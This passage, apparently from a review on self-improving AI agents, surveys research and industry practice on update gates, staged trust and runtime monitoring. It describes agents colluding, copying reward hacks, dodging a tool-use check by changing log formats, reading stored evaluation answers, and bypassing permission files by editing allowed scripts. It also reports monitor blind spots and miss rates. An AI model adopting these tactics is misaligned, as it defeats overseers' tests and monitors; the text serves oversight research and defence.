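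### When breaking a rule pays

In these studies, unsafe behaviour was mostly a side effect of learning to be useful, but an environment can also reward it directly. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) propose that each time an agent is rewarded for departing from its training, it becomes more likely to do so again, until experience outweighs training and the behaviour sustains itself.

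Their first experiment gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between solving maths problems unaided and paying more to use a coding tool. The researchers had trained one version to use the tool when appropriate, using DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one of two sample responses. After five rounds that included many easy problems, this version's tool use on hard problems had fallen from 59% to 29%, and its accuracy from 62% to 49%. Without the DPO training, accuracy on hard problems fell only from 55% to 50%, so the benefit of the training had disappeared. Skipping a tool is hardly a safety violation, but an agent could learn to skip a slow check in the same way if the last twenty checks had found nothing.

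The second experiment was about groups. Eight agents each decided whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined in. Successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, failed colluders by 0.8, and everyone else kept what they had. If p is the chance that enough others join, colluding pays on average when

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1, which means p > ½.

An agent's decision therefore depends on what it expects of the others, and one successful round can change that expectation. When four colluders were enough for collusion to succeed, 77% of untrained agents colluded. DPO reduced this to 57%, and GRPO, which reinforces the better answers in a batch of attempts, to 36%. But collusion then rose again from round to round. In one group of GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

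When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. The same kind of learning made agents more likely to follow the rule when breaking it didn't benefit them. In a third experiment, on bargaining, DPO-trained agents kept to their assigned roles for all six rounds, while untrained agents and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned theirs.

Han and colleagues show convincingly that rewards can undo training in small models. Their evidence for a sharp tipping point is weaker, because the collusion games lasted only three rounds and accuracy in the maths experiment moved up and down. The agents learned only from a history in their prompts, so clearing it would have erased what they had learned.

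### How cheating spreads among agents

Much newer models also copy rule-breaking from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

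Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between 7% and 94% comes from the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A later experiment measures the effect of a teammate's example more fairly. In it, 44% of agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheats, and 96% cheated when it contained one.

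Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because they take acceptance as permission, and because any visible cheat, accepted or not, shows them working code that passes the test. A warning from an honest teammate helped if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

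Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of the agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the set-up, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

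These agents learned in context, without any change to their weights, so the text in front of the model altered its behaviour only while it was there. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so the notes passed on little of the tendency to cheat.

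The cheat would become a persistent update if a system saved it, for example in a skill library or in training data for the next model. Many teams would save it unintentionally, because people usually save accepted work as examples. Vaid leaves open whether saving the cheat would produce lasting misbehaviour.

### Gaming the score that guides improvement

A self-improving agent can game the same test that determines which of its versions survive. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper describes a case in which researchers asked their system to stop a model from falsely claiming to have used a tool. Real tool calls left markers in the log, and a program looked for markers that the model had merely imitated in its text. One agent stopped using the markers and recorded its tool calls in another format. It scored highly because the check had nothing to find, but the fault remained. Such tricks were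 more common when the agents could see the checking code.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes two more cases. In early runs without a sandbox, agents found stored results from previous evaluations and read the answers. The researchers noticed because the agents passed a case that no agent could pass without cheating. In the other case, a change to an agent's wording raised its score but left its ability to find defects the same. Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, run into similar problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one of them recalls that the system created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

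Longer searches give a system more chances to find such flaws. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often code optimised by an agent improved on a proxy test but not on the real task. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Those agents were optimising other programs, but a self-improving agent relies on the same kind of search.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to look for faults of this kind in published runs of five systems. The paper reported at least one in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations, 74% of those in *Hyperagents* and 18% of AFlow's. These figures do not measure deliberate tampering, because the audit ignored intent and also counted errors such as attributing a result to the wrong version or leaving out a required part.

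False alarms may also account for many of the findings. In tests, the auditor wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. If a rewrite contained 15 edits and the auditor misjudged each one independently at that rate, it would report tampering in 62% of clean rewrites. The actual share is probably smaller, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering. Even so, the audit is more useful for locating possible tampering than for estimating how often agents cheat.

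### Failures that outlast their discovery

Finding an unsafe update doesn't necessarily stop the agent from using it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with small programs that had to check for permission before acting. Three language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them cheaper to run. One way to do this was to store the answer to a permission check and reuse it until the user's access token changed.

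Skipping repeated permission checks passed every test under the original rules. After four rounds, the researchers added a rule that let someone withdraw permission without changing the token. In 22 of the 24 program histories where GPT-5.6 Sol had done the rewriting, a program then acted without permission. The original program still worked correctly because it checked for permission every time. Those checks had seemed wasteful before the rule changed, and no test had given the rewriting models a reason to keep them.

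The other two models' programs did not fail this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse allowed work, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

Zhang and colleagues found two ways an unsafe program can stay in use after new tests have exposed it. The first is through old scores. In 22 of 48 longer histories, built partly from the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code, an unsafe program kept running until the end, although the archive already held a correct one. The unsafe program still had the better score, which it had earned before the rule changed. When the archived programs were rescored under the new rule, all 48 histories ended with a correct program, as judged by the original tests. On a separate set of tests, three histories still ended with an unsafe program, compared with 25 without rescoring.

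The second way is to keep the current version whenever every proposed change fails its tests. Many people would consider this rule cautious, but it leaves the current version running even when that version is unsafe. The researchers created this situation with two stronger models proposing the repairs, and in 14 cases every candidate failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original made all 14 safe.

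Recovery also depends on which version the next repair starts from. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed version, compared with only one after six rounds of editing the original. Qwen accounted for most of the gap. Devstral, another of the three editing models, repaired its programs from either starting point. Agents that faced the full tests from the beginning, or returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, ended up correct, and updating still cut their running costs by over 43%, excluding the cost of testing.

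These results are encouraging, though they come from a favourable case. Zhang and colleagues began with a program known to be correct and had tests they could trust, but an agent that has spent months writing its own notes may have neither. Its mistakes can also spread from one kind of update to another. If it turns a bad note into a skill, for example, deleting the note leaves the skill in place. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair updates derived from a mistake, or on whether a repaired agent stays safe once it resumes learning.

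### Updates that left safety unchanged or improved it

Weco AI's research agent did less reward hacking as it improved. Srikanth and colleagues tested successive versions on writing code for graphics chips, a kind of task that had not been used to choose between them. Reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, below the 39% of the company's human-built agent, although nobody had selected directly for honesty. Choosing rewrites by hidden scores makes tricks less likely to succeed. This fits what happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the checks were visible, but the result comes from one run, with no matching run that used visible scores.

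Some skill-learning methods also did no harm in Mao and colleagues' new sessions. SkillOpt scored zero on all four agents, though this was partly luck, because on OpenClaw it wrote unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved.

Mao and colleagues then tried to make two riskier methods safer on OpenClaw with a safeguard that removes unsafe passages from new skills and retires skills that later cause harm. It reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53% to 41%. A less strict version kept completion at 52%, with harm at 5.3%.

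In a comparison, the same system received information only about whether skills were useful. Harm fell to 8.0%, and completion rose to 72%. Many of the unsafe skills were probably also poor ones, so choosing more carefully for usefulness also removed some of the danger.

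## How updates are tested and how trust carries over to a changed agent

An agent that learns from its work may need less help over time, which is a reason to give it more freedom. But people base that decision on the record of an earlier version, and each lasting change makes part of that record out of date. An agent that can edit its own permission rules could also give itself more freedom without anyone's approval. A self-improving agent should therefore get as much autonomy as a static agent with the same record only if someone tests its changes before they take effect and it cannot change its permission rules. If both conditions hold, its improvements can justify more freedom in the kinds of work where tests confirm them.

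### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails each case independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after n cases without a failure is the failure rate at which that record would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound is about 3/n.

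| Cases reviewed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The agent's actual failure rate may be far below the upper bound. But with a bound of 0.6%, 60 failures in the next 10,000 cases remain possible, and whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure.

The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 500 apparently clean cases count as only about 250, and the bound rises to 1.2%. If they notice every failure and find one in 500 cases, the bound is about 0.95%. The rule doesn't apply if the next cases differ from the earlier ones or if the agent has changed.

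### Staged release in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its app prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the app draws up a treatment plan. It may prescribe only low-risk creams and other treatments applied to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's three stages.

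1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. The app then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a person.

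The third stage can't begin before 28 December. It is unclear whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or the 600th, because KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as saying that stage would cover "the next approximately 500". If physicians found no errors in 500 independent cases, the failure rate would probably be below 0.6%.

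Nolla needs the state's written approval to advance. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists further requirements, including at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops". Hard stops are cases, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that the app must block or refer to a person. A severe adverse event sends the app back to full physician review.

An agreement rate of 95% is weaker evidence than a clean record. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Some of those disagreements may be matters of taste, since physicians also disagree with each other. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state expects companies to publish both rates side by side, along with the date of each move to a new stage and the results that justified it.

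Another Utah pilot has stricter requirements, although its task looks easier. Legion Health's system only renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians check the first 250 requests before renewal and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They check the next 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99%. The acne pilot's requirements may be less strict because its drugs are low-risk. Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised.

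The pilots are also designed not to discourage referrals from the AI to a person. Companies must treat a referral as the system working correctly, and the Utah Office of AI Policy writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer referrals.

### If the system changes partway through

If the acne app had changed after case 300, only the last 200 of its 500 cases would describe the version in use. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.6%, even though the company would still report 500 cases.

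A change in the third stage would be harder to check. If the app wrote 200 prescriptions a month, physicians would review about 20 of them, not counting cases with side effects or referrals. If they found no errors in the first month, the upper bound on the new version's error rate would be 14%. Reviewing 500 cases at that rate would take 25 months, longer than the pilot. An agent that updates itself every week might never keep one version long enough to build up a useful record.

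The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocols in its approved proposal. All parties must sign any amendment, so an update that changed those methods would need their signatures. The agreement also calls for software integrity checks, which can show that a program has changed but not whether the change is safe.

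Utah faced a similar question with Doctronic, whose AI renews common medications. The system could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs its own 250. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over five groups, each would have had 50 cases and a bound of about 6%, compared with 1.2% under the new rule. The state decided that success with one group of drugs was not enough evidence about another, and the same reasoning applies to versions of an agent.

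Throwing away the whole record after every edit would be too strict, though. One way to carry some of it over is to run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If two versions made the same decision in all 10,000, they would probably differ in fewer than 0.03% of similar cases. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the rate at which they differ. The old version's 300 clean cases give a bound of 1%, so the new version's bound would be 1.03%, better than the 1.5% from its own 200 cases. (Both bounds have to hold, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.)

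If the versions gave different outputs in 100 of the stored cases, physicians could review those 100 instead of starting again. This works well when the output is a drug and a dose, but less well when an agent takes hundreds of steps and can reach the same result by different routes, or when an update was meant to change most of the agent's decisions.

### An update gate, step by step

The coding agent that learned the wrong lesson from a slow database wrote, "Always regenerate the expected results before running the tests." A good gate would stop this note from reaching the next run, roughly as follows.

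The system saves the exact text of each change, the run that prompted it and the version of the agent that wrote it. If something fails later, someone can then find out which version was running. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that also records the measured improvement that justified each accepted rule.

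**Updates should be tested on tasks the agent hasn't seen.** These should include programs with known bugs, scored by tests the agent can't edit. The note would fail these tests because the bugs would still be there. In *ETA* (2026), a framework for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, the model proposes an update without seeing the evaluation results. The system first repeats the original task and then tries new ones. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) adds a separate agent that checks for leaked answers and shortcuts before any performance test. It returns rejected updates with a written reason. This helps the proposing agent make a real correction, but could also teach it what the check misses.

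An updated agent needs its safety tests run again, because ordinary task scores won't reveal that it has stopped asking before it deletes things. Tayebati and colleagues' gate measures qualities such as task completion and correct use of tools, so a rule that made the agent skip a permission check could pass. They note that the same gate could also check safety signals. *ETA* rejects any update that makes safety worse, regardless of gains elsewhere.

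An updated agent should attempt the same tasks as the old version, since one may otherwise look better because it got easier ones. The comparison also has to allow for luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1 and changes only on tasks where exactly one version succeeds. It grows by 50% if that is the new version and shrinks by 50% if it is the old one. The test accepts the update if the stake reaches 20.

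The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 each time the new version wins a bet and by 0.5 each time it loses. The update is accepted if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better than the old one, it has at most an even chance of winning each bet. The stake then doesn't grow on average, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, or ten wins if there is one loss.

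ZayxShawn tried this on small language models whose prompts changed from round to round. In runs where no real improvement was available, a rule that kept any change with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on fresh problems. The betting test accepted almost none. Its advantage was less clear when a large improvement was available, because a simpler comparison on a fixed number of tasks also accepted only that improvement. The 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so an agent that made 100 useless proposals could still get up to five accepted on average.

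An update that improves an agent overall can still break something that used to work. Tayebati and colleagues therefore require a gain of at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the failure that prompted the update, and no loss of 0.05 or more on any measure in the other replayed cases. Their gate rejected 383 updates after replaying earlier sessions. Of these, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted them.

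Some of the 211 may have been harmless, because agents vary from run to run and each check replayed at most five sessions. Agents with the gate and its repair process scored higher than those without in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes a similar rule that also requires evidence of an overall gain. Its proofs hold only if the evaluation data meet certain conditions.

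**A new version should start with a small share of the work** while the old one handles the rest, because real work contains situations that no test covers. The trial has to be long enough to catch failures that occur only some of the time. When no earlier session is suitable for replay, Tayebati and colleagues' system monitors three new sessions to see whether the original failure returns. Three clean sessions are compatible with a failure that returns up to 63% of the time, and Tayebati and colleagues call this method much weaker than replay.

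**Updates need to be reversible.** If an update changed only a single note that nothing else has used, restoring the previous file is enough. For larger changes, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) says a rollback must also restore search indexes, links between components and any settings derived from the update. Chen and colleagues' safety survey sets a higher standard of proof for recovery than for attack, because one successful attempt proves that an attack works, while recovery has to hold everywhere the bad update might be used again. Rolling back the software also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as emailing a refund or deleting a customer record.

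### Small changes that add up

Suppose an agent asks for approval in 99% of the cases where it should, and its gate accepts any update that lowers this rate by no more than one percentage point. After 20 updates, the rate could be down to 79%, even though every update passed. The gate can prevent this by comparing each new version with a fixed, approved baseline as well as with its predecessor.

Updates that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. Suppose an agent's tests only read from the database, and it saves a note that says "If the test database is down, use the live one." Later it adds another that says "Delete all orders after each test run." The second note passes its tests because the test database is working that day. The next time the test database is down, the agent deletes real customers' orders.

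Tayebati and colleagues' system tests all the active rules together on every stored case to catch such combinations. A gain on one case can't make up for a loss on another. The tests would catch the deleted orders only if some stored case involved a broken test database, and nobody can store every combination in advance.

Chen and colleagues describe a slower kind of drift, in which a piece of information gains authority each time the agent reuses it. A comment on a web page may become evidence in a summary, then an instruction in the agent's notes, and finally a step in a saved procedure that runs a tool. Each rewrite may look like tidying up. Chen and colleagues recommend separating permission to store information from permission to act on it.

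### Which changes need a person

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* suggests stricter checks for updates that affect more of an agent's work. A fact about one project can be accepted with little testing if the agent checks it again before use, whereas a new tool may need tests on fresh tasks and a reliable way to undo the change. The table extends this idea to when a person should approve an update.

| Change | Check before it takes effect | Person's sign-off |
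|---|---|---|
| A fact about one project | Confirm the fact whenever the agent recalls it | Not usually |
| A skill or prompt used in many tasks | The full gate | If it affects payments, deletions or messages to outsiders |
| A new tool or a change to control code | The full gate, with a rehearsed rollback | If it lets the agent reach new systems or data |
| Model weights | The full gate, with the widest set of safety tests | Yes, because nobody can read what changed |
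| Permission rules, safety tests or the gate itself | Review outside the agent's control | Always |

The last row matters most, because an agent that can change its gate can get any other change accepted. Tayebati and colleagues keep the gate, the scoring system, the stored cases and the record of accepted rules out of reach of the agent's tools. The model in *ETA* can propose new skills, but can't rewrite its basic tools, controllers or safety rules.

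An agent that is barred from editing its permission file may still be able to get around it by editing a program the file allows it to run. If an agent can run a project's test script without asking and can also edit that script, it can add a command that publishes the software, and the permission file will look the same as before. Protecting the rules therefore requires protecting the programs they refer to, or asking for approval again whenever one of those programs changes. The simplest way to protect the rules and the programs is to keep them under a separate account, whose files the agent can read but not change. That works for an agent on a company's server, but is harder on a programmer's own laptop, where the agent often runs with the programmer's full access.

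### What companies say they do

Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* describes a loop that finds failures in an agent's work, tests fixes in simulations and keeps the ones that help. Customers can require human approval at any stage. Salesforce thinks manual approval can work well for one or two agents, but considers "governed autonomy" necessary for 10 to 100. It also recommends gathering several forms of evidence before accepting a change, including simulations, tests for lost abilities, adversarial cases and often human judgement.

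Some of Salesforce's other advice is less cautious. It lists "evaluators" and "permission sets" among the parts of an agent that can be improved. If the loop could change either without a person's approval, the agent might end up with an easier test or wider access. Salesforce also says it is often fine to start with a simple search that accepts the first improvement found. A similar rule accepted many useless changes in ZayxShawn's experiments. Those experiments used small models and only 40 test problems, so a company with millions of records could do much better, but only if it used enough of them in each comparison.

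There is little evidence that Salesforce's gates work. The company is testing these systems internally and with selected customers, but gives no figures for how many updates the gates reject or how many accepted updates it later had to undo. No independent test of the gates appears to be public.

Other companies describe safeguards for particular parts of the process. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, GitHub Copilot checks a saved fact about a project before using it and retires facts that go unused, while Prime Intellect's Prime Agent lets users view past updates and roll them back. Claude Code and Codex let people read and delete saved notes, which helps after a mistake but doesn't test a note before the agent uses it. The academic experiments show that gates of these general kinds can work, but not how well any of these products' safeguards do.

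Utah's pilots are more open to outside checking. The state publishes the agreements, verifies key figures in the companies' monthly reports and has independent auditors review decision records with patients' identities removed.

### People or automatic gates

The case for human sign-off is that a person can notice a problem nobody thought to test for. A programmer who read the instruction "always regenerate the expected results" would probably see the problem, even if every test had passed. A person is also outside the process that produced the update, and is harder for the agent to learn to satisfy than a fixed set of tests.

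But people can't review everything. At ten minutes each, the 383 updates that Tayebati and colleagues' gate rejected in only 16 experimental runs would have taken about 64 hours to read. Salesforce's agents handle more than 11 million calls a day. Even approving whole systems takes scarce expertise, and in a State of Utah presentation, officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals. Tired reviewers may also approve updates as readily as Claude Code users approve commands. Some harmful edits also look sensible, like the one that made an agent create a summary file for every task.

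Automatic gates can run an update instead of just reading it, but over hundreds of proposals an agent may find a gap in the tests, even without trying to deceive anyone. Tayebati and colleagues assume the agent isn't working against the gate, and their system doesn't defend against one that is. Keeping some tests hidden and replacing them regularly would help, but writing good tests takes time too.

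Matching the review method to an update's risk seems more promising than using one method for every update. Automatic gates can handle narrow, reversible changes, while people approve the gates themselves, changes to permissions, and any update that gives the agent access to something new. Reviewers should see the edited text, the test results, and the cases where the old and new versions behave differently. Companies could check both kinds of review by planting known bad updates among the real ones and counting how many get through. If people missed most of the planted updates, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, requiring their approval would delay updates without adding much safety.

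## How running agents are monitored, and what has been missed

Even careful testing misses some situations an agent will meet, so companies also monitor agents while they run. They combine several checks because each uses different information and works at a different speed.

| Check | What it has to go on | When it acts | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops to ask | Everything the agent has read about the task | Before the action | Mistakes that the agent doesn't recognise as mistakes |
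| Real-time monitor | Usually the user's requests and the action the agent proposes | Before the action | Actions exempt from review, and harm that builds up through ordinary steps |
| After-the-fact review | The record of a whole run | Hours to months later | Runs that nobody recorded or selected, and damage already done |
| Escalation to a person | The few cases that software passes on | After the software has flagged them | Cases that the software discarded |
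| Reading the model's reasoning or internal activity | Text the model writes before it acts, or signals inside the network | During or after the run | Reasoning the model doesn't write down, and signals nobody can interpret |

### The agent's own judgement

An agent that stops to ask can prevent harm before any outside check is needed. It also has more information than most monitors, since it has read the files and error messages that led to its next step.

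An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy has no reason to ask before emptying it. An agent may also understand a limit and work around it anyway. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the word "persistence" for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. When Claude Code runs from a script, it has nobody to ask, so the program ends the run if its classifier blocks too many actions.

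### The classifier in Claude Code

The real-time monitor in Claude Code's auto mode has two parts. One scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, for text meant to take control of the agent, and adds a warning if it finds any. The other, the classifier, judges what the agent is about to do. Anthropic says the classifier works in two stages.

1. A fast filter gives each action a yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
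2. If the filter flags an action, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons in writing before it decides.

Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 actions from its staff's work. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

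The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something. Removing tool output keeps out malicious text from web pages. But the classifier sometimes lacks context as a result. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The classifier did worse when Anthropic tried giving it more of the record.

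In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent might overwrite part of the project's shared history. The classifier would treat the request as permission, although the user had said nothing about history. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version it tried outweighed the benefits.

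Delegation creates a similar problem. When Claude hands work to a helper agent, Claude's instruction replaces the user's request, so everything the helper does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when Claude hands it over, and reviews the helper's actions before Claude receives the result.

### The reviewer in Codex

OpenAI's auto-review covers fewer actions, since it rules only on requests to go beyond what the sandbox or approval policy allows. The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job, and in April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

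According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent receives a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool output and the exact request. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but more of what it reads could come from an attacker or from an agent justifying itself. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

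When the reviewer refuses a request, it gives its reasons, and Codex instructs the main agent not to try to get the same result another way. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the turn. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too and can refuse it again.

### Published error rates

A monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The table also includes an outside stress test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*.

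| Monitor | Test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 ordinary actions | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands planted in 1,053 sessions | 11% | |
| Claude Code | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | |
| Claude Code | Outside stress test, 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |
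| Codex | Artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Artificial cases of malicious instructions | 0.7% | |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

These rates can't be used to rank the two products, because each company wrote its own tests. The 17% is the most realistic figure for everyday mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 0.9% for Codex covers requests that a person had approved but the reviewer refused. Since people approve some commands without reading them, a few of those refusals may have been correct.

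The stress test used 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the surroundings were. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and missed the other 115 (81%). Judging by the published rates, 51 of those misses never reached the classifier because auto mode exempts those kinds of action from review. The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it did examine. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and came from an earlier version of auto mode, so 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary work, but it shows how much a miss rate can change with the requests.

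Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier over two weeks and told Anthropic which attacks had worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again and included attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, although the new version missed about 2% of attacks that the old one had caught.

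Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious text could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. The attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate against Claude is about 0.4% if the repeats were fully independent, and about 4% if each scenario always turned out the same way.

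Anthropic's paid testers and the classifier both checked a set of planted dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to 89.6%. A person approving dozens of commands an hour therefore adds little to an automatic monitor, though someone who sees only a few difficult cases might add more.

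### From a billion decisions to fifty transcripts

Anthropic also monitors the agents that its own staff use. In its figures for August 2026, it reports about 30,000 agents running at once. If one person could follow five agents, watching them all would take 6,000 people. Automatic monitors made over a billion decisions about whether to let an action go ahead, and blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000.

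Such a low block rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the monitors rarely noticed. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the monitor's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The block rate is then

b = d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f

We know how much the monitor blocked, but not how much it missed. If all 21,000 blocks were correct and the monitor missed 17% of dangerous actions, agents attempted about 25,300 and about 4,300 went through. At the 81% miss rate from the stress test, about 90,000 would have gone through. A low block rate can therefore mean that the monitor misses most dangerous actions, not that agents rarely attempt them.

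The figure also depends on what the company counts as a decision. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a billion harmless actions would have led to four million blocks instead of 21,000. The billion therefore probably includes many routine actions that no classifier examined closely, or the classifier has changed a great deal since that test.

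To measure how often a monitor misses dangerous actions, testers have to plant some and count how many go undetected. METR has done this general kind of red-teaming (trying to defeat a safeguard) on Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems.

After-the-fact review can use the whole record of a run, so it can catch harm that no single action revealed. Automated reviewers at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If 0.1% of the rest contained something serious, people would miss about 100 serious cases a week. Anthropic could estimate the actual rate by having people read a random sample of the unread transcripts. The sample would have to be large, because finding nothing serious in 300 transcripts would still be compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 1,000 missed cases a week.

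Outside the safety team, too, agents produce more than staff can easily read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was checking the practice environments where it trains models, because models learn to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

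Code is easier to monitor completely, since most companies already require review before a change is added to shared software. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every proposed code change inside the company. This catches faults in an agent's code, but it can miss actions such as emailing the wrong customer or deleting a file, which may not involve a proposed code change.

### Reading what the model writes or computes

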